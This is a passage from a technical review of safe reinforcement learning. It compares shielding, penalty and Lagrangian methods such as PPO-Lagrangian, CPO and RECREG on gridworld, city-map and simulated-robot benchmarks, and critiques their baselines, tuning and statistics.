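PPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared to learn the constraint, but shielded PPO clearly outperformed them in every task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that constrained methods may converge slowly when the limit is very strict.

Their settings support this explanation. Each update used 2,048 steps of experience, so a run of 25,000 steps allowed only 12 updates. The Lagrange multiplier started at 10. Under the update rule given earlier, if the agent has no accidents, the multiplier falls at each update by the learning rate η times the cost limit. With η = 0.5 and a 5% limit, 12 updates would lower it only from 10 to 9.7. On the bridges, 97 updates with a 1% limit would lower it to 9.5. PPO-Lagrangian was therefore close to PPO with a fixed penalty of 10.

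At that weight, an attempt to earn 1 isn't worth making if the chance of an accident exceeds 10%. An agent early in training can easily exceed that on a slippery grid, so the penalty may stop it from exploring. The accident rate is also hard to estimate from so little data. If the agent wanders until time runs out, a batch on the bridges contains only three full episodes, far too few to estimate a fall rate of 1%.

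To give the constrained methods a better chance, the researchers loosened the limit to 50% and trained for up to a million steps, with three runs per method. CPO then reached the best policy in media streaming and on the 9 × 9 grid while staying roughly within the limit, but it took much longer than shielded PPO. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge on either of these tasks, and neither method converged on the bridges or the larger colour-bomb grid.

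These longer runs aren't conclusive. With batches of 20,000 steps, a million steps allowed only 50 updates of the multiplier, which still started at 10. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attribute PPO-Lagrangian's failure to the multiplier's slow convergence.

Later tests by Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that constrained methods can learn at least the smallest grid. On a similar 9 × 9 colour-bomb task, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both earned the full return of 1 and broke the rule in about 3% of episodes, within a 5% limit. The multiplier also started at 10 or 100 in those tests, so a high starting value alone doesn't rule out success. The Q-learning agents in the same tests reduced their random exploration over 250,000 steps, so training probably lasted much longer than 25,000 steps. On the bridge, however, both constrained methods earned nothing, so that failure seems more persistent.

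### A slippery cliff and a patrolling adversary

To make shields easier to use, Pranger and Könighofer built TempestPy, a Python library that computes a shield and connects it to standard reinforcement learning software. MiniGridSafe, their extension of a popular set of gridworlds, adds slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat and other moving actors. The software computes the risk of every action once, before training.

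They compared masked PPO with ordinary PPO on two grids, with five runs for each setting. Both versions came from the same software library, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the mask.

The first grid has a slippery cliff beside lava. On a slippery tile, the agent has a 10% chance of sliding north or south, depending on which way the tile tilts. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. Ordinary PPO reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. Pranger and Könighofer conclude that good task performance does not imply safety.

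However, their ordinary PPO is a penalty baseline rather than unconstrained PPO, because the reward already includes a penalty of 1 for harm. The falls may continue because that reward favours them.

For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and a safe detour takes ten steps longer than a shortcut beside the lava. The detour is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, relative to a shortcut with no risk. If the shortcut carries a probability p of falling, it is worth about (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. PPO should therefore take the shortcut whenever p is below about 4.8%. Making it avoid a 1% risk would take a penalty of about 9, and a 0.1% risk would take about 95. The experiment therefore compares shields with strict thresholds to a penalty that may be far too small to enforce them. PPO with a larger penalty would be a fairer comparison, although it might learn more slowly.

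*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) does tune these baselines. It tries six penalties between 0.1 and 1, as well as several cost limits and multiplier step sizes. It keeps the penalty that gives the fewest violations, and the Lagrangian settings that give the fewest violations while still solving the task. But none of the penalties it tries is larger than the 1 that Pranger and Könighofer used.

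In the second grid, an adversary patrols a fixed route. The agent earns 1 at the goal, loses 1 if the adversary catches it, and loses 0.01 at every step. The shield has a risk threshold of zero and assumes the adversary could make any move. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. Ordinary PPO's reward stayed low, and the number of times the adversary caught it kept rising.

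Pranger and Könighofer explain that the shield lets the agent concentrate on the task, because it no longer has to learn to avoid the adversary. This helps, but the reward may also have contributed to the gap. An agent loses as much reward by wandering for 100 steps as by being caught. If being caught ends the episode, an agent that hasn't yet found the goal has little incentive to avoid the adversary.

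### Two shields with the same knowledge

*RECREG*, the method with a backup policy and a per-step risk budget, has an exact mode that receives the true transition probabilities. The allowance shield receives them too, so comparing the two avoids the largest imbalance in the other experiments. Goodall and Belardinelli ran this comparison on four tasks with ten runs per method and averaged the results over the last 100 training episodes. They also tested PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which had no model, on versions of the same tasks. Each cell below gives the return, followed by the share of episodes that broke the safety rule.

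| Task and limit | RECREG, exact | Allowance shield | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, 4% | −21.4; 4.9% | −26.0; 1.0% | −25.0; 1.0% | −23.2; 4.3% |
| Bridge crossing, 5% | 1.00; 0.0% | 0.93; 2.2% | 0.00; 4.1% | 0.00; 1.8% |
| Colour bombs, 15 × 15, 1% | 26.3; 0.3% | 19.0; 1.5% | 19.1; 3.2% | 11.3; 2.6% |
| Small Pacman, 1% | 0.995; 0.3% | 0.966; 0.7% | 0.978; 10.9% | 0.485; 2.7% |

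Some of these tasks differ from the earlier ones of the same name. In media streaming, the reward and the rule are swapped, so the agent now loses 1 for each fast action and must never let the buffer run empty. In the colour-bomb grid, the agent goes back to a random starting cell after reaching a goal, so the return counts the goals it reaches in 250 steps. The safety rule there requires memory because, after touching a bomb, the agent has ten steps to reach a marked cell and stay there for two steps. The small Pacman game has 8,124 states and a single piece of food worth 1.

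RECREG's exact mode earned more reward than the allowance shield in every task. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the allowance shield's larger action space. At each step, RECREG's task policy only has to choose a move, while an agent behind the allowance shield also has to choose an allowance for every possible next state. With five possible next states and 20 levels for each allowance, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations. PPO can choose the allowances one at a time, but it still has to learn which combinations work well.

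In theory, the allowance shield should do at least as well as RECREG, because it permits the best policy within the limit and RECREG's step budgets may rule that policy out. RECREG's policy in the colour-bomb grid broke the rule in only 0.3% of episodes, so policies that respect the 1% limit can apparently earn at least 26.3. PPO behind the allowance shield earned 28% less than that because it had a harder problem to learn.

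The action space may not explain the whole gap, however, because the methods also used different learners. RECREG used Q-learning with a table, which stores a separate value for every action in every state and works well when there are only a few thousand states. RECREG also used each step of experience to update its values for every possible state of the rule's memory, of which the colour-bomb rule has 22. The allowance shield used PPO with a neural network, without these extra updates. Testing both shields with the same learner would show how much of the gap comes from the action space.

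The safety limits may not have matched either. The settings for the allowance shield list a single bound of 1%. If that bound applied to all four tasks, it was a quarter of RECREG's limit in media streaming and a fifth of RECREG's limit on the bridge. The shield's 1.0% violation rate in media streaming is consistent with this. The main results give a 1% limit for the colour-bomb grid, where the difference in return was largest, but an appendix lists 2.5% for RECREG on that grid.

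The last two columns can be used to judge how much knowing the dynamics helped. It helped a lot in Pacman, where the ghost caught the PPO-Lagrangian agent in 10.9% of episodes, compared with 0.7% for the allowance shield, although PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more. On the bridge, both shielded agents usually reached the goal, while both constrained methods earned nothing. In media streaming, PPO-Lagrangian matched the allowance shield's violation rate and had a slightly higher return without a model. In the colour-bomb grid, the two had almost the same return, but the allowance shield broke the rule about half as often.

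Safety also lowered the return in the colour-bomb grid. Unconstrained Q-learning had a return of 32.7 there but broke the rule in every episode. RECREG's exact mode reduced violations to 0.3%, with a return about 20% lower.

### Giving every method the same information

A shielded agent may beat PPO-Lagrangian because shielding uses information better or because the shield is given more information. The experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can't separate these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the safety dynamics is a strong assumption, and note that most work on shielding makes it. The documentation for their software, *Probabilistic Shielding*, recommends the shield only when the designer knows the safety dynamics or a conservative approximation of them.

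One response is to compare only methods with similar information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does this for learning speed. It compares its shield, which learns the dynamics, with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and leaves out two shields that receive the dynamics in advance.

Another option is to give the safety model to the baselines. The designer could use it to build a simulator, train PPO-Lagrangian there, and count only the accidents that happen afterwards in the real environment. A penalty method could also penalize the agent for the calculated risk of each step rather than for actual falls. On the slippery bridge from the previous section, where each step has a 1% chance of a fall, a penalty weight of 10 would subtract 0.1 from the reward at every step. If a fall ends the episode, the expected total penalty would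 be the same as when penalizing actual falls. But the agent would learn about the danger on its first step, whereas an agent penalized only for falls would need about 100 steps on average to experience one.

If a shield still outperformed these baselines, the advantage would have to come from blocking actions. None of the experiments above makes this comparison with PPO or a constrained method, so they mainly show that an accurate safety model is valuable and that a shield is one workable way to use it.

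### Exact risks, exact optima and repeated runs

Small environments partly make up for their simplicity by letting us calculate many of the answers instead of estimating them. For an ordinary policy on the 400-cell bridge grid, solving 400 linear equations gives the chance of ever touching lava. These are the equations for β without the minimum, because the policy already fixes the probability of each action.

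The researchers build their shields with exact calculations but judge the trained agents mostly by sampled episodes, which can be too few to check strict limits. Each media-streaming run of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had about 625 episodes, with a 0.1% bound on the probability of a violation. A policy that broke the rule twice as often as permitted would still have a 29% chance of completing 625 episodes without a violation. Their theorem proves that the shielded agent meets the bound, but it does not apply to PPO-Lagrangian or CPO.

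In Goodall and Belardinelli's comparison, the allowance shield broke the colour-bomb rule in 1.5% of episodes, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. The excess over the 1% limit could be due to chance, or the program could have departed from the theory. An exact calculation for the trained policies could show which.

A linear program can also calculate the best possible return for the smaller tasks. The one from the section on constrained optimisation needs some changes, because these tasks discount rewards but not risk. One solution is to use a separate variable for each cell, move and time step. The 9 × 9 grid then needs 81 × 4 × 100 = 32,400 variables, or about twice that if the program must track whether the agent has already touched a bomb. A standard solver can still handle this, but Pacman with all its coins has far too many states.

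Neither Hamel-De le Court and colleagues nor Goodall and Belardinelli report this optimum as a benchmark, and Pranger and Könighofer compare their agents only with each other. The optimum would be especially useful in media streaming, where a negative return is hard to interpret by itself. With it, readers could tell whether the shielded agent was close to the best policy or had learned only part of the task.

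Small tasks also make repeated runs quick. RECREG's exact mode ran at about 2,000 steps per second on a 15 × 15 grid, so 100,000 steps take 50 seconds and 100 runs of that length take less than an hour and a half. PPO is slower, but these experiments could still have used far more than three to ten runs per setting.

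## Small-grid experiments in which safety must be learned

Most designers can't read slip probabilities and hazard positions from a program's code. Without this information, a shield has to learn which actions are dangerous from the agent's experience, as penalty and multiplier methods do. On small grids, these learned shields usually had fewer accidents than the constrained baselines. However, some sacrificed much of their task performance to achieve this, and some of the baselines had settings that made them easy to beat.

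### A list of past mistakes

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) built an early and very simple learned shield in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*. Their program, ShieldPPO, keeps a table of every state and action that led to a catastrophe and masks that action in that state from then on. They tested it on LavaGrid, where about 94% of episodes have no lava and the rest have lava on a random set of tiles. The agent sees only a code for the arrangement, not the lava itself, so it can't apply what it learned in one arrangement to another. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for stepping into lava.

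Only ShieldPPO reliably found the best policy. CPO found a fairly good one, PPO-Lagrangian ended with a negative return, and PPO usually learned not to move. Under these rewards, ignoring the smaller ones for each step, moving is worthwhile only if the chance of hitting lava is below about 1%. PPO was therefore a baseline with a very heavily weighted penalty, and it stopped exploring, as theory predicts. Ten agents sharing one table of mistakes reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

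The table works only because the environment immediately signals to the agent which action was the mistake. In practice, an accident may become unavoidable many steps before it happens. Shperberg and colleagues suggest finding the cause by running a simulator backwards, or by asking experts, as aviation investigators do.

The table also doesn't record how likely harm is. In the two-route example, the agent would fall on the short route after about 10 attempts on average and on the long route after about 100, and the shield would block each route after the first fall there. The agent would then have to stay put, even though the long route was well within the 5% limit.

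### Two city maps

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* is the broadest of these comparisons, testing a penalty, a Lagrange multiplier and two kinds of shield against PPO. It uses LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. In the original *LogiCity* (2024) task, other cars and pedestrians follow logical rules, such as stopping near an ambulance, and the agent loses reward for each rule it breaks.

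The new experiments are much simpler. The agent starts in a fixed cell, has to reach a fixed goal, and observes only its coordinates and whether it is school time. Half of the episodes take place in school time, when pedestrians stand on the shortest route. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Entering a pedestrian's cell or a military zone ends the episode with no reward, so the reward somewhat discourages violations even when PPO has no safety mechanism.

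| | Large map | Stochastic map |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 43 × 43 | 23 × 23 |
| Longest episode | 800 steps | 250 steps |
| Pedestrians in school time | 8 | 3 |
| Military zone | Yes | No |
| Chance of a forced repeat | None | 30% per step |

On the large map, a direct walk to the goal would take 40 moves, but the military zone is in the way. Going around the end of the zone takes at least 78 moves.

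On the stochastic map, the goal is 20 cells straight ahead. At each step, the agent has a 30% chance of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it chose. An agent that walks towards a pedestrian and tries to turn at the last moment therefore hits the pedestrian 30% of the time. The risk falls to 9% if it starts trying to turn one cell earlier, and to 2.7% if it starts two cells earlier.

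The first of the two shields is the one-step logic shield described earlier, which multiplies each move's probability by the chance that the move is safe. Its rules check only the cell that a move leads to, so moving next to a pedestrian counts as completely safe.

### Learning how safe a whole option is

The second shield, probabilistic option shielding (POS), evaluates several moves at once. An option is a series of moves that the agent treats as a single choice. The researchers define four options, each of which takes the agent to the next intersection in a different compass direction. POS multiplies PPO's probability of choosing each option by the estimated chance that the agent will complete it without a violation.

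A separate network, the safety critic, learns these estimates. After each move, it shifts its estimate for the current cell and option towards

(safety of this move) × (1 if the option ends here, otherwise the estimate for the next cell).

The logic rules give the move a safety value. The rules are correct and the sensors have no noise, so this value is 1 for a safe move and 0 for an unsafe one.

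Suppose an option takes three moves and the third hits a pedestrian. All three estimates start at 0.5, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target.

| Estimate at | Start | After run 1 | After run 2 | After run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Second cell | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Third cell | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.06 |

Information about a collision moves back only one cell per run, so after three collisions the estimate at the first cell, where the agent chooses the option, has hardly changed. The neural critic in the main experiments reduces this problem because it is trained repeatedly on stored moves, so one collision can contribute to many updates.

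The researchers prove that if no option lasts longer than N moves, applying the exact version of this update N times gives the correct probabilities. These probabilities don't depend on which options the agent tends to choose, so the critic can learn from data collected by any policy, including data from before the main training.

On the stochastic map, the risk at a cell depends on the agent's previous move, because the agent may have to repeat it. The critic receives only the coordinates and the school-time signal, not the previous move, so it can learn only an average over the ways of arriving at that cell.

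### Results with and without pretraining

Each method trained for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. POS used either a critic that learned alongside the policy or one trained beforehand. All the baselines except the one-step shield also chose among the four options. The table gives the reduction in total violations compared with each baseline.

| Baseline | Map | POS, critic learned alongside | POS, pretrained critic |
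|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety mechanism | Large | 87% | Near-zero violations |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Large | 83% | Near-zero violations |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Stochastic | 80% | 99% |
| PPO with reward penalty | Stochastic | 79% | 99% |
| PPO with one-step shield | Stochastic | 75% | 98% |

These reductions didn't cost POS its task performance. It learned a near-optimal policy on both maps, as every method did on the stochastic map.

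The pretrained results need more caution. To learn that an option is dangerous, the critic needs examples of unsafe moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* doesn't state whether the violation totals include those from pretraining, and there could be many. A simpler version of the critic stores its estimates in a table, starts each at 0.5 and initially moves it a tenth of the way to its target with each update. At that rate, an estimate needs 22 updates from unsafe moves to fall below 0.05. The reductions of 75% to 87% are safer to quote, because the critic used for them learned during the same run in which the researchers counted violations.

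On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never reached the goal. The cause is more likely to be poor exploration than the shield's short lookahead, because PPO without a shield also failed when it chose single moves. An agent that makes 800 random moves on an open grid typically ends up less than 30 cells from where it started, while the goal is at least 78 moves away. An agent that travels from intersection to intersection needs far fewer choices to cover the same distance.

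The options therefore explain much of the difference between the two shields on this map, and the researchers designed those options by hand. The experiments don't include PPO over options with the one-step shield checking each move, which would have been a useful baseline. Moves on the large map always go as chosen, so with correct rules that agent should never enter a hazard, even without a critic. This combination wouldn't be enough on the stochastic map, because of the forced repeats, so the comparison there is a fairer test of the critic.

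### Tuning the penalty and the multiplier

On the large map, all six reward penalties tested, from 0.1 to 1, gave a return of zero and between 139 and 147 violations. Without a penalty, PPO over the same options learned the task, so even a penalty of 0.1 prevented learning.

An agent that has never found the goal has only the penalty to learn from, even if the goal is worth 1. PPO software also commonly rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. With this rescaling, a penalty of 0.1 has about the same effect as a penalty of 1 until some other reward appears, which would explain why the violation counts were so similar. For the same reason, smaller penalties might not have helped. Introducing the penalty only after the agent had found the goal might have worked better.

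The researchers ran PPO-Lagrangian three times with each combination of four cost limits and four multiplier step sizes. These are the results on the large map, with the return first and the number of violations second.

| Cost limit | Step 0.01 | Step 0.02 | Step 0.05 | Step 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607; 817 | 0.405; 638 | 0.203; 370 | 0.000; 206 |
| 0.05 | 0.608; 828 | 0.602; 773 | 0.094; 339 | 0.000; 211 |
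| 0.15 | 0.609; 864 | 0.408; 593 | 0.101; 329 | 0.000; 270 |
| 0.3 | 0.610; 835 | 0.606; 832 | 0.402; 481 | 0.164; 350 |

In the settings with returns of 0.405 and 0.203, one and two of the three runs, respectively, apparently never learned the task. Those returns are almost exactly two-thirds and one-third of 0.607, and the reported errors match too. Part of the fall in violations therefore comes from averaging successful runs with failed ones, which also makes the trade between return and safety look smooth. No setting combined a return near 0.6 with fewer than 773 violations.

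The totals also exaggerate how safe the failed agents were, because these agents had fewer accidents mainly by starting fewer episodes. A return of 0.61 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 100 moves, so a successful agent fits roughly 5,000 episodes into 500,000 steps. With 773 violations, it breaks a rule in about 15% of them. An agent that never reaches the goal uses all 800 steps of an episode unless it has an accident, so it gets through fewer than 800 episodes. The penalised agents' 140 or so violations therefore occur in at least 18% of their episodes.

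The same arithmetic changes the comparison on the stochastic map. A return of 0.74 means about 30 moves per episode, or about 16,000 episodes in a run. The Lagrangian agents had between 77 and 95 violations at every setting, or about 0.5% of episodes, while the cost limits were 0, 2%, 5% and 15%. If the program measured cost per episode in the usual way, the agents were well within every limit except zero over the whole run, and there was little to push the multiplier up. The 80% and 99% reductions are real, but the selected baseline had a limit of 2% and a violation rate only about a quarter of that. A much lower limit with a larger step size would have been a harder test.

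A Lagrangian setting had to solve the task to be selected, but a penalty didn't. This made no practical difference on the large map, where no penalty solved the task. On the stochastic map, violations fell from 112 with a penalty of 0.1 to 94 with a penalty of 0.9, and return stayed about the same, so penalties above 1 would have been worth trying.

Choosing the best of 16 settings from three runs each also favours lucky results. In the tuning runs on the stochastic map, the selected Lagrangian setting had 77 violations and the selected penalty setting had 94. But in the final runs, POS with the critic learned alongside had 80% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent and 79% fewer than the penalised one. The Lagrangian agent therefore had at least as many violations as the penalised agent, so its advantage in tuning was probably luck. On the large map, a similar calculation suggests that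 PPO-Lagrangian had only about a quarter fewer violations than PPO with no safety mechanism.

### Learning the model or only the risk

Goodall and Belardinelli also tested two versions of RECREG that start without the transition probabilities. The model-based version counts how often each action leads to each next state and uses these frequencies to estimate an action's risk over the next few steps. The model-free version directly learns a table that stores, for each state and action, the estimated chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the backup policy takes over after that action.

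They compared both with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which replaces PPO with TRPO. Each table cell gives the return, then the share of episodes with a violation, averaged over ten runs.

| Task and limit | RECREG, model-free | RECREG, model-based | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, 4% | −21.7; 3.9% | −22.9; 1.5% | −25.0; 1.0% | −24.1; 1.4% | −23.2; 4.3% |
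| Bridge crossing, 5% | 1.00; 0.2% | 1.00; 0.2% | 0.00; 4.1% | 0.00; 6.1% | 0.00; 1.8% |
| Bridge crossing, second version, 1% | 0.67; 0.5% | 0.68; 1.5% | 0.69; 2.1% | 0.50; 0.6% | 0.59; 0.7% |
| Colour bombs, 9 × 9, 5% | 0.91; 0.4% | 0.71; 2.0% | 1.00; 2.6% | 1.00; 2.6% | 1.00; 3.1% |
| Colour bombs, 15 × 15, 1% | 26.5; 2.1% | 23.2; 0.4% | 19.1; 3.2% | 21.3; 2.1% | 11.3; 2.6% |
| Small Pacman, 1% | 0.91; 10.6% | 0.06; 1.6% | 0.98; 10.9% | 0.98; 10.6% | 0.49; 2.7% |

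The learned shields did best on the first bridge, where no constrained method earned any return. On the small colour-bomb grid, the constrained methods did better, earning the full return within the limit. Both versions of RECREG earned less and took much less risk than the limit allowed. The learned shields' returns varied widely between runs on this grid, so a few runs probably failed badly while the rest did well.

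In Pacman, with every method that learned to collect the food reliably, the ghost caught the agent in more than 10% of episodes. The model-based shield reduced this to 1.6%, still above the 1% limit, but its agent almost never got the food. A strict risk budget may be part of the reason. If the limit is spread evenly over 100 steps, each action is allowed a risk of only 0.01%. The program estimates risk from about 8,000 simulated continuations, so a single simulated collision is enough to block an action.

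These results also indicate how much knowledge of the environment helps, because the exact version of RECREG uses the same learner and differs mainly in the information it has. In Pacman, the exact version broke the rule in only 0.3% of episodes. Without the transition probabilities, the learner either lost nearly all of its return or broke the rule thirty times as often. On the first bridge, removing them made almost no difference. Pacman has about twenty times as many states as the bridge, and its ghost moves partly at random, so there is far more to learn.

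Goodall and Belardinelli write that RECREG matches its theoretical limit in almost all cases. But across all nine tasks in their appendix, each learned version met the stated limit in only five, compared with three for PPO-Lagrangian and four for TRPO-Lagrangian. Some of the misses are small. The model-free version would also pass on the 15 × 15 grid under the 2.5% limit listed in the appendix.

All these figures come from the end of training, so they leave out the harm the agents did while learning. The researchers acknowledge that a learned shield can let unsafe actions through early on. The shield also needs to learn efficiently from its data. On one colour-bomb task, removing the extra updates that RECREG makes for every possible state of the rule's memory slowed learning and left the model-free version with a low probability of staying safe.

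### Knowing the moves but not the odds

A designer may know which states can follow each action without knowing how likely each state is. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their program estimates a range for each probability and recomputes the shield as the ranges narrow.

Suppose an action has an estimated risk between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound of 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound of 10% and allows it. The robust shield is more cautious, but the agent never tries the blocked action, so the range never narrows. The shield therefore treats a rarely tried action much like one that experience has shown to be dangerous.

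Brorholt and colleagues let the agent make a random move 5% of the time, and the shield doesn't check these moves. They acknowledge that avoiding violations during training competes directly with finding a safe and rewarding final policy. In a 100-step episode, the agent makes about five unchecked moves, which would be hard to accept on a machine that can injure someone.

The experiments used Q-learning, and each was repeated 100 times. In one of the five environments, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The results there show that the agent does worse when it doesn't know the odds of being dragged in.

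| Agent | Return | Final policy's chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, penalty for violations | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield with learned probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The two shields were about equally safe, but the agent with the learned shield earned less than half as much reward. The unshielded agent earned the most by crashing in nearly every episode, despite what the researchers call a strong penalty.

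How far ahead the learned shield looked also mattered. When it looked only 6 steps ahead, the agent earned a reward of 24.61 but had a 47.1% chance of a violation. With 25 steps, the reward fell to 22.16 and the chance of a violation to 21.5%. In another environment, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let it take the risky road, with a 40.1% chance of a violation. Looking 100 steps ahead reduced this chance to zero.

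Updating the shield more often didn't always help. In a grid where the agent must get past a predator, updates every 250 episodes gave a return of −10.74 and a 9.7% chance of a violation, while updates every 1,500 episodes gave 6.17 and 3.7%. An early shield rests on few observations and may confine the agent to a poor route. In an aircraft task, a robust shield eventually steered the agent toward a mediocre route because the agent had used that route more often and its risk was less uncertain. The final policy there broke the rule in about 8% of episodes, although the threshold for individual actions was 5%.

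### How much harm the agent needs to see

Penalties, multipliers and learned shields all depend on evidence of harm, which comes from accidents unless the designer supplies it. One accident may be enough to identify a hazard that always causes harm, but identifying a small risk takes far more data.

If a shield allows an action only after the agent has shown with 95% confidence that the action's risk of an accident is at most 1%, the agent needs 299 tries without an accident, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. An action with a true risk of 0.5% is acceptable, but the agent has a 78% chance of at least one accident in 299 tries, so it would usually fail to show that the action is safe enough. Testing all four moves in every cell of an 8 × 8 grid would take about 76,500 tries. An agent that learns each cell separately can't avoid this testing, except in cells it doesn't need.

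Prior knowledge reduces the number of accidents. In LogiCity, the rules determine whether a move is unsafe before the agent makes it, and the critic's update target for an unsafe move is zero whatever happens next. In principle, the critic could therefore learn from unsafe moves that the agent considered but didn't make. The published method learns only from moves that the agent has made, so the agent must commit violations for the critic to get this information.

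A model that generalises between similar states can also reduce accidents but not eliminate them. In continuous tasks, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reports temporary violations early in training, while the learned model is still poorly calibrated. By the end of training, the shield prevents all violations, although the policy is still unsafe without it.

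## Benchmarks with simulated robots and continuous movement

A robot's position, speed and joint angles vary continuously, so nobody can list its states in a table or check every action in advance. The exact shields used on the small grids therefore don't apply directly, and penalties and multipliers have to rely on a neural network to generalise to states it hasn't seen. On simulated robots with long training runs, constrained methods keep average cost near the limit far more reliably than they kept accident rates down on the grids. Shields still prevent almost all violations, but researchers have mostly tested them on much simpler machines.

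### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym (2019) became the model for these benchmarks. Its 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium, added running robots that must stay below a speed limit. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives results for six speed-limit tasks and eight navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, after 10 million training steps and with a cost limit of 25. The table shows five of these 14 tasks, with the return first and the cost second.

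| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 5,978; 958 | 3,262; 12 | 3,099; 14 | 3,184; 15 | 2,637; 21 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 9,116; 960 | 6,624; 6 | 6,465; 0.2 | 6,489; 14 | 6,342; 126 |
| Point robot, goals, level 1 | 25.4; 56 | 13.0; 26 | 20.5; 29 | 15.0; 34 | 1.6; 31 |
| Point robot, goals, level 2 | 25.5; 159 | 2.0; 41 | 2.5; 41 | 2.2; 38 | 0.3; 66 |
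| Car, buttons, level 1 | 17.5; 374 | 0.3; 56 | 0.8; 38 | 0.2; 32 | −2.1; 44 |

PPO exceeded the cost limit in all 14 tasks. CPO stayed within it in all six speed-limit tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian did so in five. The eight navigation tasks were much harder for both constrained methods. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in three of them and CPO in none, although CPO had the higher return of the two in six. On the second goal task, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 92% lower than PPO's, yet its average cost of 41 was still over the limit. The standard deviation of that cost was 61, so a few very bad runs or episodes may account for much of the excess.

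PPO with early termination, a cruder method from Sun and colleagues, achieved higher reward than PPO-Lagrangian in all eight navigation tasks, and its average cost never exceeded 25. In five of the tasks the cost was exactly 25.00 with no variation, which suggests that the agent used up its whole budget before the program ended the episode. This approach is sensible for a machine that can be safely switched off partway through a job, but not for an aircraft.

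OmniSafe also compares its own PPO with the versions in two other software libraries. On the swimming robot, the three versions had average returns of 38, 113 and 274. A safe method's margin over PPO can therefore depend heavily on which implementation of PPO it is compared with.

### Eight tasks and 500 million steps

CRAX, the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, runs the simulation on graphics processors, which makes much longer training practical. It has eight tasks. In three of them, a simple rolling robot travels between goals, circles a point or pushes a block, and in a fourth, a robot arm reaches for a target. In the other four, legged robots must move forward while obeying a speed limit, crouching under a low ceiling, stepping between hazards or keeping certain feet off the ground. Each task has three levels of difficulty. For example, the six-legged robot must keep two, three or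 four feet raised, depending on the level.

Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds, for 500 million steps per run, and measured the final policy over 128 episodes. Each run was a thousand times as long as the longest main run on small environments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. A method wins a task at a given level if it has the highest return among the methods that stay under the cost limit of 25. There are eight tasks at three levels, so 24 wins are possible in total.

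| Method | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Safe overall | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 2 |
| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% | 1 |
| PPO with Sauté budget | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% | 8 |
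| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% | 58% | 3 |

PPO was safe in three of the 24 cases, where it happened to stay below the cost limit even though it ignored cost.

Subtracting the cost from the reward is the same as using a fixed penalty weight of 1. On the easiest humanoid speed task, this cut the cost from 1,153 to 1.0, far below what the rule required. On the easiest block-pushing task, it cut the cost only from 228 to 151. The same weight was too heavy for the humanoid and far too light for the block-pushing robot, as theory predicts. The published tuning experiments don't vary this weight, so the 50% figure applies to a weight of 1 and not to penalties in general.

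PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit only once, with a cost of 25.3, but its returns were weak. On the hardest goal task, it had a return of 7.0 at a cost of 18.8, while P3O reached 56.0 at a cost of 23.5, both within the limit.

Tomilin and colleagues tried two remedies on the hardest levels. Training first on the easier levels raised returns for the walking robot among hazards and the crouching humanoid, but not on the goal task. Starting from a policy that PPO had trained without constraints helped only the walking robot. In the arm task, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit after such a start, so a competent but unsafe policy can apparently be a poor starting point.

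### Near misses and empty wins

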